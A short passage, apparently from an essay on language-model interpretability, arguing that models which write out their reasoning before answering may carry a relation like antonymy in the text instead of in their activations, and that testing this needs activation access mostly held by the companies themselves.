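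The strongest current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. The antonym experiments almost always required an answer within a few tokens, so the model had to carry the relation in its activations. A model that first writes "the pairs are opposites" has put the relation into the text, where it can attend to it while answering. Its internal state might then be the same for open-ended and multiple-choice questions just because the same words precede both answers. Testing this requires access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their strongest models, so for now their own researchers would have to do most of this work.
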